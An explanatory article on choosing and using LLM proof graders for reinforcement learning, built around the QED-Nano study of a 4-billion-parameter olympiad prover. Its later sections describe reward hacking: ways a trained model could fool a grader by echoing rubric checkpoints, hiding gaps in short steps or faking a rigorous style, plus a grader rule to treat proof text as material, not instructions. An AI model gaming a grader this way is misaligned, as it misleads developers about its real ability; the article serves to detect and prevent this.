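*QED-Nano* (April 2026) describes in detail how one team chose a grader and trained with it. The team wanted to train a model with only 4 billion parameters to write olympiad proofs. They collected about 5,000 problems from forums and competitions, after removing those with obvious gaps in their solutions and any from 2025 contests. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a marking scheme for each problem, using the method of Ma and colleagues.

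The team tested graders on two sets. One had 438 human-graded solutions to 22 MathArena problems. The other used 60 problems from the training data, with grades from Gemini 3 Pro in place of human grades.

The error measure matched the way GRPO uses grades. For each problem, the team subtracted the grader's average score from each of its scores, did the same with the reference grades, and averaged the absolute differences between the two sets of results. A grader that marks every proof two points too low therefore has an error of 0, but a grader that scores a valid proof below flawed ones has an error above 0.

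On the MathArena solutions, the team compared five prompts with GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort.

| Prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| Strict marking-scheme prompt | 1.21 |
| GIMO | 1.36 |
| Flexible marking-scheme prompt | 1.43 |
| Simple | 1.56 |
| OPC | 1.57 |

GIMO, the prompt that demands rigour at every step, came second. Its harshness causes many false rejections when a grader must give a verdict, but harshness that lowers every proof's grade equally doesn't change which proof is selected.

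The strict prompt came out ahead, which seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that strict instructions made three models worse at ranking proofs. GPT-OSS-20B may need more guidance because it is a smaller model. The measures also differ, and rank agreement ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

The prompt's name is also misleading. The paper describes the prompt as rejecting solutions that deviate from the marking scheme, but the printed version instructs the grader to map a valid alternative method to checkpoints with the same logical role. It also instructs the grader to "auto-penalize" a proof for omitting a step in the scheme. Candidate A would recover some of the points under the first instruction and lose points under the second for the missing factorisation. The team did not test how the grader treated alternative proofs, so the 1.21 doesn't show that penalising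 them improves grading.

On the 60 training problems, the team compared models and tried adding a reference solution.

| Grader | Scheme only | Scheme and reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 1.16 | 1.24 |

Adding the reference solution made all three slightly worse. The test measures agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, which also wrote the schemes, so a grader given only the scheme may agree with Gemini partly because nothing else influences its score. But the team saw no sign that the reference solution would help enough to justify the extra reading, so they left it out.

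It chose GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort because the better options reduced the error by at most 0.03. Speed matters because each training batch contained 1,024 proofs to grade, 16 for each of 64 problems. With 16 attempts per problem, only 2–3% of problems had no successful proof.

### What the training achieved

The model was first trained to imitate proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained with GRPO. During GRPO training it was also trained to work in rounds, with a separate model, which was not being trained, summarising its progress after each round. The table shows average grades from Gemini 3 Pro on two sets of proof problems, and accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, whose problems have final answers.

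| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| QED-Nano | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| QED-Nano, combining many attempts | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.3% | 38.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7% | 66.7% | 83.2% |

Reinforcement learning added more than 11 points on ProofBench but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench, where imitation had already doubled the score. The model gained 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench, whose problems have known answers, even though it had not trained on answer-only questions. This gain is the best evidence that it learned mathematics and not just how to get high marks from a grader.

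QED-Nano also scored higher than GPT-OSS-20B, the model that graded its training proofs, although its lead on IMO-ProofBench is within the variation between runs. A grader with a marking scheme can apparently be used to train a model to write better proofs than the grader would write itself.

The team looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets higher grades without writing better proofs. An experienced evaluator read a sample of proofs and agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's grades on most of them, though Gemini was sometimes slightly too generous. The one large disagreement was over IMO 2025 Problem 2, where the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps in a long calculation. The team did not think this was deliberate, because other models had tried similar approaches.

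This check is reassuring but limited, because it compared human judgement with the grader used for evaluation, while any exploitation would have targeted GPT-OSS-20B. Scores from both graders rose during training, so the model was not just exploiting errors that only GPT-OSS-20B makes. Exploitation need not be deliberate, since training reinforces whatever earns a reward. The evaluator also noticed that the model strongly preferred heavy computation in geometry, which can hide mistakes. Comparing how often such proofs appear, and how often their errors go unnoticed, before and after training would show whether the reward encouraged this style.

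### When demands for rigour reduce accuracy

The team also ran QED-Nano in a search modelled on DeepSeekMath-V2's, in which the model grades its own solutions and revises the best ones. The search raised the average grade on IMO-ProofBench from 40% to 54% but used 17 times as many tokens. It lowered accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench from 66.3% to 58.3%.

According to the team, this happens because a model often reaches the right final answer by skipping details or making a reasonable simplifying assumption. The grader is instructed to reject such solutions, and the revisions that replace them look more rigorous but can be less accurate. The effect depends on the model, since the same search raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8%. A developer who wants both proofs and final answers should therefore test the grader separately on each.

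### How a model could exploit a proof grader

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reportedly had this problem. According to the podcast episode *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026), a single language model graded proofs against a rubric in the training run for the company's M2 model. As an illustration, the hosts suggest that a model would find and exploit even a slight preference in the grader for length or a confident tone. The episode is a second-hand account, so it is weak evidence about how common the problem is.

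#### Echoing checkpoints

A model trained on grades from a marking scheme could learn to write sentences that resemble the scheme's checkpoints, even if it never sees the scheme. If mentioning a standard lemma often earns a point, proofs that mention several such lemmas will get higher rewards on average. The example scheme printed in *QED-Nano* gives one point to a proof that can "state or prove" an inequality, so stating it without proof is enough. Ma and colleagues' grader already gave too much credit to flawed proofs that mirrored the structure of the scheme.

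A better grader can't entirely prevent this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. Even strong graders using the rubric sometimes preferred responses that graders without it judged worse. A proof can reach every checkpoint in a marking scheme and still contain invalid steps between them, so the scheme needs to cap the score when the central claim is false.

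#### Writing short, plausible steps

To get past a step-level grader, a model could spread a gap over several short steps that each look harmless. It could also leave out the hard part, as candidate C does. If every step must pass, the grader is also more likely to reject a correct proof when it is longer, so training may favour proofs that omit difficult material.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards each step separately instead of combining the results into one score. This gives the model more precise feedback on what it did well. But every statement in C before its conclusion is true, so those steps could all earn a reward even though the proof fails. Adding a reward for the complete argument would reduce this problem.

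#### Imitating a rigorous style

A holistic grader judges a proof from its text alone, so careful formatting, explicit case headings and phrases such as "we now verify" may make it more likely to accept the proof. A strict prompt could make this worse if the grader looks for signs of justification without checking the justification. Mahdavi and colleagues suspected that their trained grader had learned to rely on such signs. If so, training a model against that grader would reward the model for producing them.

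Pessimistic aggregation makes it harder for a model to learn gradually how to deceive the grader. Under a mean rule, a flawed proof that passes three checks gets more reward than one that passes two, so the model can improve its deception a little at a time. The pessimistic rule gives a flawed proof no reward until it passes every check. But a proof that exploits an error shared by all the checks still gets the full reward, however many checks there are.

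### What exploitation looks like in training

The clearest sign of exploitation is a reward that keeps rising after the work has stopped improving. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observed this on school-level arithmetic problems graded by a small Qwen model. The grader's scores climbed sharply, but accuracy peaked early. The trained model had learned to add excessive brackets and HTML tags. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model prevented the worst of this behavior. *QED-Nano* did not use such a penalty.

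Weak graders seem easier to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained models on medical questions with either a weak or a strong grader. With the weak grader, performance on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, performance was still improving when training ended.

A strong grader can still be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that fooled GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1.

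Some safeguards take little effort to add. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on textbook proofs and removes the model's private reasoning before grading. Its prompt tells the grader to treat everything in the proof as material to evaluate, never as instructions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reduces the reward for very long responses, which limits the benefit of padding.

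Throughout training, a developer should also grade a sample of proofs with a model that isn't used to compute the reward. The Nemotron team did this with GPT-5.5 on 133 problems, and the scores GPT-5.5 gave rose along with the reward. But different models can make the same grading mistakes, as the 2026 IMO result showed. Human experts should therefore mark some of the highest-rewarded proofs at several points in training, because any trick the model has learned for earning reward is most likely to appear in those proofs.
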